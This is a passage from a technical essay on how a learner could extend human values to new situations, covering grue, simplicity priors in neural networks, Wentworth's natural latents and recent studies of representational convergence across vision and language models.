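If Lewis is right, nature determines which language we should use to measure simplicity. Its basic words would name the perfectly natural properties (mass and charge are the usual examples), and the complexity of any other property would be the length of its definition in those words. The definition of "grue" would then be longer than that of "green" for every speaker, including one who grew up saying "grue". Bhogal's *The Package Deal Account of Naturalness* lists induction, along with laws, causation and reference, among the things Lewis thought we could not adequately explain without distinguishing natural properties from others.

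The main difficulty is finding out which properties are natural. No observation before t distinguishes a world where green is the natural property from one where grue is, so a learner has to favour the natural properties before it has any evidence about which they are. Physics may help, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* warn that even with a final theory, it may be far from obvious how to settle questions about perfect naturalness, and that the ranking of less natural properties may depend heavily on which methods of building complex predicates we allow. As in the programmer's problem, two people who agree on the basic words can still disagree about which of two definitions is shorter because they disagree about the grammar.

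Other philosophers doubt the distinction itself. Dorr and Hawthorne report in *Naturalness* that some of their colleagues have adopted it enthusiastically, while others see it as a grave turn for the worse in metaphysics. *Is Naturalness Natural?* applies Lewis's standard to his own idea and argues that being a perfectly natural property is not itself a very natural property.

Armstrong advised ignoring an unexplained reversal of a preference, as people ignore grue-type hypotheses. That advice depends on a vocabulary in which "a high balance" is a single concept and "a high balance until block N, then a low one" is a combination of two. People already have such a vocabulary, perhaps from habit and perhaps because it matches real divisions in nature. A learning system has to get it from its design or from what it has learned about other things.

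### Why a learner needs some bias

The no-free-lunch theorems are learning theory's version of Goodman's problem. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible ways of assigning yes-or-no labels. Each labelling that assigns yes to an unseen example has a counterpart that assigns no and is otherwise identical. If both are equally likely, the training data carry no information about the unseen example. Likewise, if a learner gives equal weight to all 2^n ways of extending a value, its training data carry no information about how the value applies to new situations.

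In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argued that Wolpert's average over labellings has little to do with real problems. If fair coin flips produce a string of bits, the chance that some program describes it with at least k fewer bits is at most 2^(1−k). For a saving of 20 bits, that is less than two in a million. Nearly all the labellings in the average are therefore incompressible noise, but trained networks can compress the labels of many real data sets by a wide margin. The researchers also turned rows of tables, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained image networks on them. The networks did well even though the images had no spatial structure, and the researchers attributed almost all of this success to a general bias toward simple functions.

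This is good evidence that one bias can suit many factual problems, but it doesn't show that the same bias suits values. Sterkenburg names Goldblum and colleagues among those who have brought theories of universal prediction into the debate about deep learning, but he is more sceptical about the role of simplicity. He argues that an idealised universal predictor succeeds because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and that it is unclear what a preference for short descriptions adds. He also restates the older lesson that every learning algorithm has restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

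### Measuring a network's bias

A neural network's prior implicitly defines a language of description. If a network computes a function f with probability P(f) when its weights are random, then −log₂ P(f) is in effect the length of f's description in that language. For small networks, researchers can estimate these probabilities directly.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did so for Boolean functions of seven inputs. Such a function gives a yes-or-no answer to each of the 128 combinations of seven bits, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, they wrote each function's 128 answers as a string and applied a Lempel–Ziv complexity measure, which is based on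 how much of the string repeats earlier parts.

With ordinary starting weights, the probability of any particular function fell by about half for each extra bit of complexity, roughly as a simplicity prior requires. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the network was about as likely to produce a function of high complexity as one of low complexity.

In an idealised version, there are 2^K functions at each complexity level K from 0 to 127, and every level has the same total probability, 1/128. The entropy is 70.5 bits, made up of 7 bits to pick a level and an average of 63.5 bits to pick a function within it. The effective number of candidates is therefore about 10^21. This is far below 10^38 but still very large, so the bias concentrates the probability on a few candidates only when it is combined with data.

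In the experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained the network on 64 of the 128 combinations until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set. When the target function was simple, the network usually got most of the test cases right, while a learner that picked at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance. The network also did poorly when the target was very complex.

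The idealised version shows why. A target of complexity k has probability 2^(−k)/128, or 2^(−k−7). An unrelated function matches all 64 training answers by luck with probability 2^−64, so all the unrelated functions that fit have a combined probability of about 2^−64. The odds in favour of the target are therefore

$$\frac{2^{-k-7}}{2^{-64}}=2^{57-k}$$

The odds are more than 100 billion to one in favour of the target for k = 20, and about nine trillion to one against it for k = 100. This calculation leaves out close relatives of the target, such as the same function with one exception, which match the training data more often than chance would predict. The ordinary network most often settled on a function simpler than its target. If the right extension of a value is a complex function in the network's language, this bias towards simplicity makes the network less likely to learn it.

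A somewhat weaker bias gave much worse results on simple targets. Mingard and colleagues increased the spread of the starting weights eightfold, which pushes this type of network into a regime where small differences in the input grow from layer to layer. They estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That was too little to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity, and training did not make up the difference. In the idealised version, if each extra bit multiplied a function's probability by 2^−0.9 instead of 2^−1, the most complex level would have more than 6,000 times the total probability of the simplest. A learner can therefore strongly favour simple functions and still spread most of its probability over complex ones.

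These results come from a very small network, and the evidence from larger tasks is less direct. In networks that sort images of digits and objects, a weaker bias also went with more errors, but the researchers could not calculate the full probabilities for these networks. On Boolean functions, several measures of complexity give similar rankings, so the results probably don't depend on the Lempel–Ziv measure. The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) reports no known comparisons of this kind for popular image data sets.

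### What is simple for a network

For networks of this kind, probability therefore does concentrate when the target is simple, but it concentrates on what is simple for the network, which can differ sharply from what is simple for a person or in a programming language. For example, the parity of k chosen bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A programmer can write this rule in one short line, but it is very hard for a network that learns in small steps, because knowing any k − 1 of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, and a partly correct rule does no better than guessing. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that the difficulty grows exponentially with k for networks with one hidden layer.

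Changing a network's activation function can change its language of description. Each unit applies this function to its input, and the most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) builds on findings that networks' bias toward simple functions comes from ReLU, and describes a method for learning other activation functions, some of which favour more complex functions. For image classification, the best learned activation functions were nearly identical to the standard ones. For tables of data, regression and several other tasks, activation functions that favoured more complexity worked better. Engineers chose ReLU because it performed well on tasks they could test, which is no reason to think it provides a good language for human values.

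Training data change the language further. Goldblum and colleagues had untrained GPT-2 models (an early family of language models) generate strings of ten binary symbols. Strings that repeated a short pattern were exponentially more common than patternless ones, and this bias was even stronger in models already trained on text. The researchers also tested GPT-3, a larger successor, on number sequences from formulas using addition, multiplication and integer division, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions of GPT-3 assigned simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did.

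Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, build this dependence on the learner into their theory. They describe a trained network as choosing the rule with the lowest total cost, which for N training examples is

$$L(p)+N\,d(p)$$

Here L(p) is the length of rule p, and d(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its errors. If one rule is 80 bits longer than another but saves a tenth of a bit per example, its total is lower after 800 examples. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched from simple features to more complex but more accurate ones as the number of examples, N, grew, roughly where the theory predicted. L depends on the learner, because the learner's built-in operations may already contain knowledge about the task. For the two accounts of the happy videos, d is zero, so the choice between them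 depends only on their lengths in the learner's own language.

Pretraining on human writing may bring a model's language of description closer to ours. People write "green" often and "grue" hardly ever, so a model that learns to predict their words also learns which predicates are entrenched. Goodman's appeal to entrenchment may therefore explain how a language model comes to share our categories better than it justifies trusting them. Entrenchment makes bizarre reversals longer to describe, but it leaves open whether "make people happy" is shorter than "make videos of happy people" in the model's language, and whether the same one would be shorter in a model with a different design. Such agreement would be more likely if the structure of the world led many different learners to the same concepts, which could then serve as the basic words of a common language.

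## Natural abstractions and when they are unique

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that the world does supply a common vocabulary of this kind. An example in Nate Soares's *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023) shows why this is plausible. The task is to predict the velocity of one molecule in a box of gas after a long time. Someone who knew the starting positions almost perfectly and could simulate every collision would get it right. Anyone with much less knowledge or computing power, even a superintelligent machine, could do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends only on the average energy of the molecules. A slightly better model of the gas would not improve the prediction, because the collisions scramble everything except the energy. A machine and a physics student making this prediction would therefore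 both use the average energy.

A natural abstraction is a summary of this sort, one that many different learners would come to use because it is what matters for predicting the rest of the world. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims about them:

- The information in one part of the world that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the part itself.
- Most human concepts are summaries of this kind.
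- A wide range of learning systems converge on approximately the same summaries.

Each claim could fail while the others held. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, because metal draws heat from the hand faster. Physics provides a summary here, temperature, but the human concept of felt coldness does not match it. And even if people used the best summaries, a machine with other senses or other tasks might not need them.

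### Natural concepts and simple ones

A natural concept need not be simple. If a printer puts the same million random digits into every copy of a book, anyone who wants to predict what is in unopened copies should remember exactly those digits, which have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Conversely, "whether this cubic centimetre of air contains an odd number of molecules" is simple to define but useless for predicting the air across the room.

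Naturalness in Wentworth's sense depends on which parts of the world carry information about which others. Unlike description length, it does not depend on the choice of language. A learner with a good statistical model of its surroundings can also check whether a given summary is natural, whereas no observation could identify Lewis's natural properties.

### Mediators and redundant information

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes this idea precise. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent uses in its model but does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. They may use completely different latents, but they assign the same probability to every possible observation of X₁ and X₂.

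A latent Λ is a mediator if the two parts are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid \Lambda)=P(X_1\mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid \Lambda)$$

For example, earlier rolls of a loaded die help predict the next one only for someone who doesn't already know how the die is loaded.

A latent R is redundant if each part is enough to work it out:

$$R=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it, because any patch of the frame shows the colour.

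A natural latent meets both conditions. It contains everything that one part reveals about the other, and nothing that is missing from either part.

These definitions have a strong consequence, which is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator with the value λ, and let p be the probability, given λ, that f₁(X₁) equals some value a. Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, p is also the probability that both of them equal a. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, so the probability that both equal a is p × p. Therefore

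$$p=p^2$$

and p is either 0 or 1. Once λ is known, R has no freedom left. Intuitively, both parts carry a record of R, and the mediator is the only channel through which they could have come to share it.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains enough information to calculate it. It is also the largest redundant variable. If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same two parts, each is both a mediator and redundant, so each determines the other. They contain the same information, though their names and units may differ.

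### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent can be calculated from Bob's, whatever mediator Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" direction follows from the result above. For the "only if" direction, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This is a valid mediator because once X₁ is known, nothing about it remains uncertain, so it is independent of X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

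Temperature is the standard example. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium and room conditions, two well-separated cubic millimetres each hold about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and the average speed of the molecules in either part fixes the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. This meets the redundancy condition, because both parts give almost exactly the same reading. It also meets the mediation condition, because once the temperature is known, the details of the molecules' motion in one part don't help predict the details in the other. Chaotic collisions have destroyed any connection between those details.

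If Alice thinks in degrees and Bob in average energy per molecule, each can convert the other's figure. If Bob instead remembers the position and speed of every molecule in the first part, he can still calculate the temperature, but Alice cannot recover his list. Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, but the reverse is guaranteed only when both latents are natural.

### How close is close enough

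Real cases almost never meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure, in bits, how badly a latent fails them. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is simply whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time will almost certainly give a majority of heads in both batches. The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is very close to one half. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough check gives a similar figure. 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, about 6 per cent of the possible biases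 lie that close to one half, and in those cases there is about one bit of uncertainty about the median.

Under the approximate theorem, the mediator determines the redundant variable to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The true figure, from a normal approximation, is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but useful.

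The median is still not a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches have in common. The next table compares several summaries of the coin. The 0.058 comes from Wentworth and Lorell, and the other figures are approximate calculations for the same coin.

| Summary | Information the batches still share, given the summary | Uncertainty about the summary after seeing one batch |
|---|---|---|
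| Nothing | 3.9 bits | 0 bits |
| Median of the first batch | 2.9 bits | at most 0.058 bits |
| Bias to the nearest tenth | about 1 bit | 0.3 bits |
| Exact bias | 0 bits | unlimited |
| Full record of the first batch | 0 bits | up to about 720 bits |

No row has a zero in both columns. Rounding the bias more finely leaves less shared information outside the summary but makes the summary harder to determine from a single batch. The same tradeoff applies to the temperature of a gas, though there only the last of many digits is ambiguous.

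The 2025 theorems need only two observed parts and come with explicit error bounds, so they answer an objection Soares raised to Wentworth's earlier work. One of Wentworth's earlier theorems concerned an infinite collection of variables, and Soares complained that he could not get it to yield anything for finite ones. He wanted to understand concepts such as "window", and there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth conceded that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty of extending the results to finite approximations".

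### What uniqueness does for extrapolation

Suppose a learner has to work out what people mean by "temperature" from a few labelled examples. An enormous number of variables could fit the labels. But if the learner knows that the word refers to the natural latent over separate parts of a gas, only one candidate remains, apart from differences in units and notation. The learner doesn't need a simplicity prior, however many other variables fit the labels.

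The result can also apply to situations that neither agent has seen yet, because the probabilities they have to agree on can include observations from those situations. If Alice and Bob both predict correctly how a gas would behave at a temperature nobody has produced, and the two conditions still hold there, their concepts will match at that temperature too.

The first of two open questions is which natural latent a set of examples refers to. "How happy this person is" may be a natural latent over the person's words and actions through the day, while "what this video shows" may be one over separate copies of the same file. Both concepts can be natural, and the happy videos fit both. The theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob could each translate either concept, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other as a goal.

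Natural latents also leave open what people want done with a variable. In Filan's example, his bank balance is redundant over the bank's records and his own statements, and the length of the Bitcoin chain is redundant over thousands of computers. A preference for a high balance up to a certain block and a low one afterwards is a function of these two redundant variables. Natural latents do not exclude this preference, so a learner still needs a simplicity prior, or something like it, to rule out such arbitrary exceptions.

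The theorem determines the information in a concept but not the words used to express it, so it does not always rule out "grue". If two chips of an emerald reveal its colour but not when it was first observed, "green" meets the redundancy condition and "grue" fails it. If each chip also carries a date stamp, then colour and date together are a natural latent, and so are grueness and date together, because each pair can be calculated from the other.

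### When there is no natural latent

Two observed parts have an exact natural latent only if some function of one part always equals some function of the other, and the parts are otherwise independent. Many systems don't meet these conditions. For example, three flips of a coin of unknown bias have no useful natural latent. It would have to be possible to determine the latent from each flip alone, so it could at most distinguish heads from tails. But flips of the same coin often differ, so the latent could only be a constant, and a constant does not make the flips independent. Grouping many flips into two batches helps because each batch gives a decent estimate of the bias.

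Everyday concepts have a similar problem at small scales. A single atom isn't enough to tell whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is redundant over larger parts such as the face, the bark and the genome, but not over atoms. In other cases, the information is only in the combination of parts. If one bit is random and a second is either a copy of it or its opposite, it takes both bits to tell which. A machine whose state depends on how all its components are arranged may be like this, and redundancy in the strict sense misses such concepts.

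Soares raised a more general form of this difficulty. In another result, Wentworth assumed that a short summary of the evidence exists and derived a convenient mathematical form for the probabilities. Soares replied that most of the result came from that assumption, and that he wanted to know when and why such summaries exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. The 2025 paper narrows it by stating the exact condition for a natural latent to exist, but how often the world meets that condition, even approximately, is still an empirical question.

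The hypothesis also requires the shared information to be compact, but the paper does not show that natural latents are small. For example, if two parts are identical copies of an encyclopedia, the natural latent over them is the whole text. Wentworth has acknowledged that he once claimed more about compactness than his mathematics supported.

### When the features come apart

An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of one part matches some feature of the other with probability 1, and model splintering breaks that match.

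The concept of death provides an example. Let X₁ be whether a person's heart is beating and X₂ whether their brain is working, both observed after enough time for the failure of one to have stopped the other. Before modern surgery the two readings always matched, so "alive or dead" was an exact natural latent over them. Now suppose surgeons begin stopping hearts during operations, so that the readings disagree for one person in 10,000. Each reading is trivially a mediator, and each can be predicted from the other with at most 0.0015 bits of uncertainty. Both are therefore excellent approximate natural latents by the theorem's standards, and they are nearly equivalent. But they disagree about patients whose hearts have been stopped for surgery, who are the only people whose status is in question.

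The errors are averages over everything that might happen, so a disagreement in rare cases adds almost nothing to them. Two versions of a concept that differ in one situation in a million can be equivalent to within about 0.00002 bits. Even the exact theorem places no constraint on situations that both agents consider impossible. A system that acquires new powers may make rare situations common, which would make the disagreement large.

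One promising reply from defenders of natural abstractions is to look at more parts. Breathing, speech, memory and the response to pain all depend on the brain, and most of them return if surgeons restart the heart in time. A latent that tracks the brain is therefore redundant over many signs of life, while one that tracks the heartbeat predicts them much less accurately. Considering more signs could thus favor one latent clearly where the choice had looked open. But the reply works only if the learner considers the right signs and no sufficiently strange technology separates those signs from one another too.

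Some changes replace the natural latents altogether. In a gas, temperature and pressure summarise what separate regions have in common. When the gas cools into a rigid solid, the position and orientation of the whole object become natural latents, because you can tell from any small piece roughly where the others are. A learner that had known only gases would need a new concept, and none of its old goals would be guaranteed to carry over to it.

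### Choosing the parts

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, but a different division can give a different natural latent. For example, two cylinders of gas whose pistons press against each other have the same pressure but may have different temperatures. The natural latent between the cylinders is pressure alone, while between separate regions within one cylinder it is pressure and temperature together.

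The problem gets worse if agents can redescribe the whole system. Suppose two particles are both near the left end of a long box or both near the right end, and each jitters by a small, independent, normally distributed amount. You can tell from either particle's position which end they are at, so "left or right" is very nearly a natural latent over the two positions. But the same system can be described, without losing any information, by the particles' centre of mass and the distance from one to the other. If the jitter has the same variance for both particles, these two numbers are independent. You can't tell from the distance which end the particles are at, and the only natural latent over the new variables is a constant.

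Wentworth answers this objection by arguing that physics is local. Things mostly affect their immediate surroundings, so a learner has good reason to divide the world into patches of space and time rather than use variables that mix distant patches. How the learner describes the inside of each patch does not matter, because redundancy and mediation do not depend on the encoding. Locality excludes many perverse divisions, but it is a less convincing reason to exclude the centre of mass, which mixes distant particles and which physicists use all the time. The 2025 theorems do not settle the dispute, because they assume agreement about the parts.

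Even when the parts are chosen sensibly, there may be a great many natural latents. One can form about a billion different groups from 30 dogs, and the grey ones with three legs share properties that the others lack. Each group may support its own natural latent, so choosing what to summarise can again involve the exponential number of options that first raised the problem. Soares expects "lots and lots" of natural abstractions once the notion is loose enough to cover windows. A mind's design, training and objectives would then heavily influence which of them it uses.

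Wentworth thinks the useful concepts form a roughly discrete set. In his view, a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no continuous range of slightly different tree-like concepts to choose from. Clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups, give this some support. They often reach the same few solutions from different starting points, and a cluster like "dog" appears whether one sorts animals by their genomes or by their faces and fur. The theorem provides less support, because it compares natural latents over the same parts and does not cover how many sets of parts deserve attention.

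### Differences between learners

Another objection is that shared concepts reflect similarities between learners more than any structure in the world. A system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", while an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera does not. Different goals can also lead to different concepts. For example, two agents might have identical views of a six-by-six board of black and white pixels, on which they can flip the colour of any pixel. One agent earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other earns points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle".

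Wentworth accepts that narrow systems may use different concepts. But he claims that they draw on a common set, and that a highly capable, general-purpose system must be able to use nearly all of it, learning new concepts as it needs them. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but will learn one quickly in a snowstorm. Concepts outside this set are possible in principle, but Wentworth expects a system that relied on them to need vastly more computation or data. If the two agents had to share the pixel board, each would have reason to learn the other's concepts, because it would have to predict the other's moves.

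This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since any concept a system lacks could be one it has not needed yet. The 2025 theorems avoid the issue by assuming that both agents already make the same predictions about the same observations. The two cameras do not meet that condition for colour, though they might for brightness. In the pixel game, the pixels of a random starting board share no information, so "top half" is not a natural latent over them and comes from the agent's goal. To the extent that human concepts also come from human goals, the theorems do not imply that a machine would share them.

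Agreement on predictions also doesn't show how hard it would be to translate between two agents' concepts. The product of two large prime numbers determines the primes completely, yet nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them. Similarly, a person's concept could be an exact function of a machine's internal state and still be impossible to extract in practice. Wentworth has accepted this criticism of his earlier results, and it applies equally to the new ones, which cover what information a latent contains but not how a system stores it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. For artificial systems, that means looking inside trained networks to see what concepts they contain and in what form.

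## Whether trained networks converge on the same concepts

Trained networks offer a partial test of Wentworth's claim that a wide range of learners converge on the same summaries of the world. If he is right, networks with different designs and training data should organise the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers can measure this similarity, but in 2026 they disagreed about how to interpret the measurements.

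A network turns each input into a list of numbers, the activity of its units at some layer. This list, called the network's representation of the input, can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. One network's coordinates don't correspond to another's, and the two networks may have different numbers of them. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs, or give one images and the other their captions, and compare how the points lie relative to one another within each network.

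### Two measures of similarity

Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how much two networks agree on which inputs lie close together. The score is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks share, averaged over all n inputs. A score of 1 means that every input has the same k neighbours in both networks. Two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities at once. Each network provides an n-by-n table K of the similarities between inputs, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. CKA treats the two tables as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

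$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^{A}_{ij}K^{B}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^{A}_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^{B}_{ij})^2}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1. The two measures can disagree completely, as they do for these two imaginary networks, which place eight photographs along a line.

| Photographs | Positions in network A | Positions in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 |
| Two cats | 10 and 11 | 30 and 31 |
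| Two cars | 20 and 21 | 0 and 1 |
| Two boats | 30 and 31 | 20 and 21 |

In both networks, each photograph's nearest neighbour is the other photograph of the same kind, so the overlap at k = 1 is perfect. But the networks arrange the four kinds differently, with dogs next to cats in A and between cars and boats in B. So CKA, which in one dimension equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, is only about 0.000004. The overlap also falls to one third at k = 3, because only one of each photograph's three nearest neighbours, the other of its kind, is the same in both networks.

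### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their architecture or whether they learn from text, images or other data. If the hypothesis held in full, any concept in one capable network would have a counterpart in every other capable network.

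Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each pair of models, they measured the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10), using the best-matching pair of layers. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap was modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Back into Plato's Cave* with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, and got 0.135. On average, the two models shared 1.35 of each input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

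### Width, depth and chance

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated.

Wider networks tend to get higher CKA scores by chance. In a space with very many dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated sets of points produce similar tables. For n random points with d independent coordinates in each network, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). The model pairs that Gröger and colleagues compared had ratios of d to n between 0.19 and 8, which would give chance scores between about 0.16 and 0.89. Real networks spread their activity less evenly across dimensions, so their chance scores are lower, but they still tend to rise with width. Nearest-neighbour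 overlap mostly avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on k and n.

The other is depth. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of that many noisy scores will be well above a typical one.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by randomly shuffling the captions among the images many times and repeating the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceeded, then rescaled the scores so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

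Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

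### Larger test sets

Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of a set of 1,024 inputs, however, so two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million image–caption pairs, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. When k stayed at 1 per cent of the growing collection, the overlap between vision and language models was stable.

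Koepke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, a vision model finds another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car, and both are reasonable neighbours.

A caption leaves out much of what an image shows, so the researchers also tested whether longer descriptions would close the gap. They gave language models captions of up to 500 words and compared how vision and language models ranked the distances between all pairs of images in a standard collection. Agreement improved with caption length up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off at only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. Language models agreed closely with one another about the fine ordering within a category, so this ordering was not just noise.

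More capable language models may not close the gap either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 of them on the original 1,024 pairs. When they ranked the models by scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer ones did not continue the upward trend of 2024. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by skill at predicting text.

This coarse agreement rules out the more far-fetched ways of extending human values, because networks that group inputs in broadly the same way will all separate happy people from share prices. But the difference between "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" is finer, and vision and language models agree much less about fine distinctions.

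### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

Nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways. It covers only close pairs of inputs rather than all pairs, and it depends only on which inputs are nearest rather than on the size of each similarity. Gröger and colleagues attributed their result to the first difference. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that the second matters more.

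To separate the two, the paper uses a measure that covers the whole set but leaves distances out of the score. It compares two networks' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. A tree over 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. All 204 vision–language pairs scored above chance after calibration, and the score generally rose with capability, as nearest-neighbour overlap did.

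You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here D_A and D_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.1, 39 per cent of the neighbour score and 35 per cent of the tree score remained. At τ = 0.01, the figures were 5.8 and 5.5 per cent. Some loss is inevitable at τ = 0.01, where a 1 per cent mismatch in length reduces a link's weight by 63 per cent. The scores' rise with capability also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the loss itself. Networks thus seem to agree better on which inputs are related than on how closely they are related.

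### Criteria of different strength

In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argued that the studies disagreed partly because they used different standards of agreement. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour, but the reverse does not hold. In its ideal form, the Platonic hypothesis is that networks agree on all distances, but the main evidence for it is agreement on neighbours.

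They also tested the minimum spanning trees used by You and colleagues. Such a tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those that vision and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap at k = 1 and is weak evidence of agreement across the whole set.

In discussing Koepke's collapse, Shi and colleagues point out that a fixed k covers shorter distances as a collection grows. In their test, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap barely changed for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting point. The change of scale explains why the larger test is harder, but the disagreement at that scale is still real.

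Their criticism of the calibration is more damaging. The chance level of CKA grows with the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses, and searching for the best layers bases the correction on the layers where that level is highest. Calibration can therefore penalise larger models too much. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in CKA kept its original direction after calibration in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

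These trends are too fragile, though, to be a reliable basis for predicting that future systems will share our concepts. Two of the four families had only three model sizes each, too few to rule out chance. In another family, normalising the data differently changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.70 to −1.00, and the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

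Shi and colleagues tested whether vision and language models have the same concepts and only stretch the distances between them differently. They looked for a single curve that would convert one network's distances into the other's while keeping their order. Beyond a simple rescaling and shift, such a curve explained at most about 0.1 per cent of the remaining mismatch, so the models ordered the distances differently.

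### Untrained networks and different answers

Calibration compares a similarity score with the score for mismatched inputs, but it is also useful to compare it with the score for untrained networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, while versions with random weights averaged 0.864.

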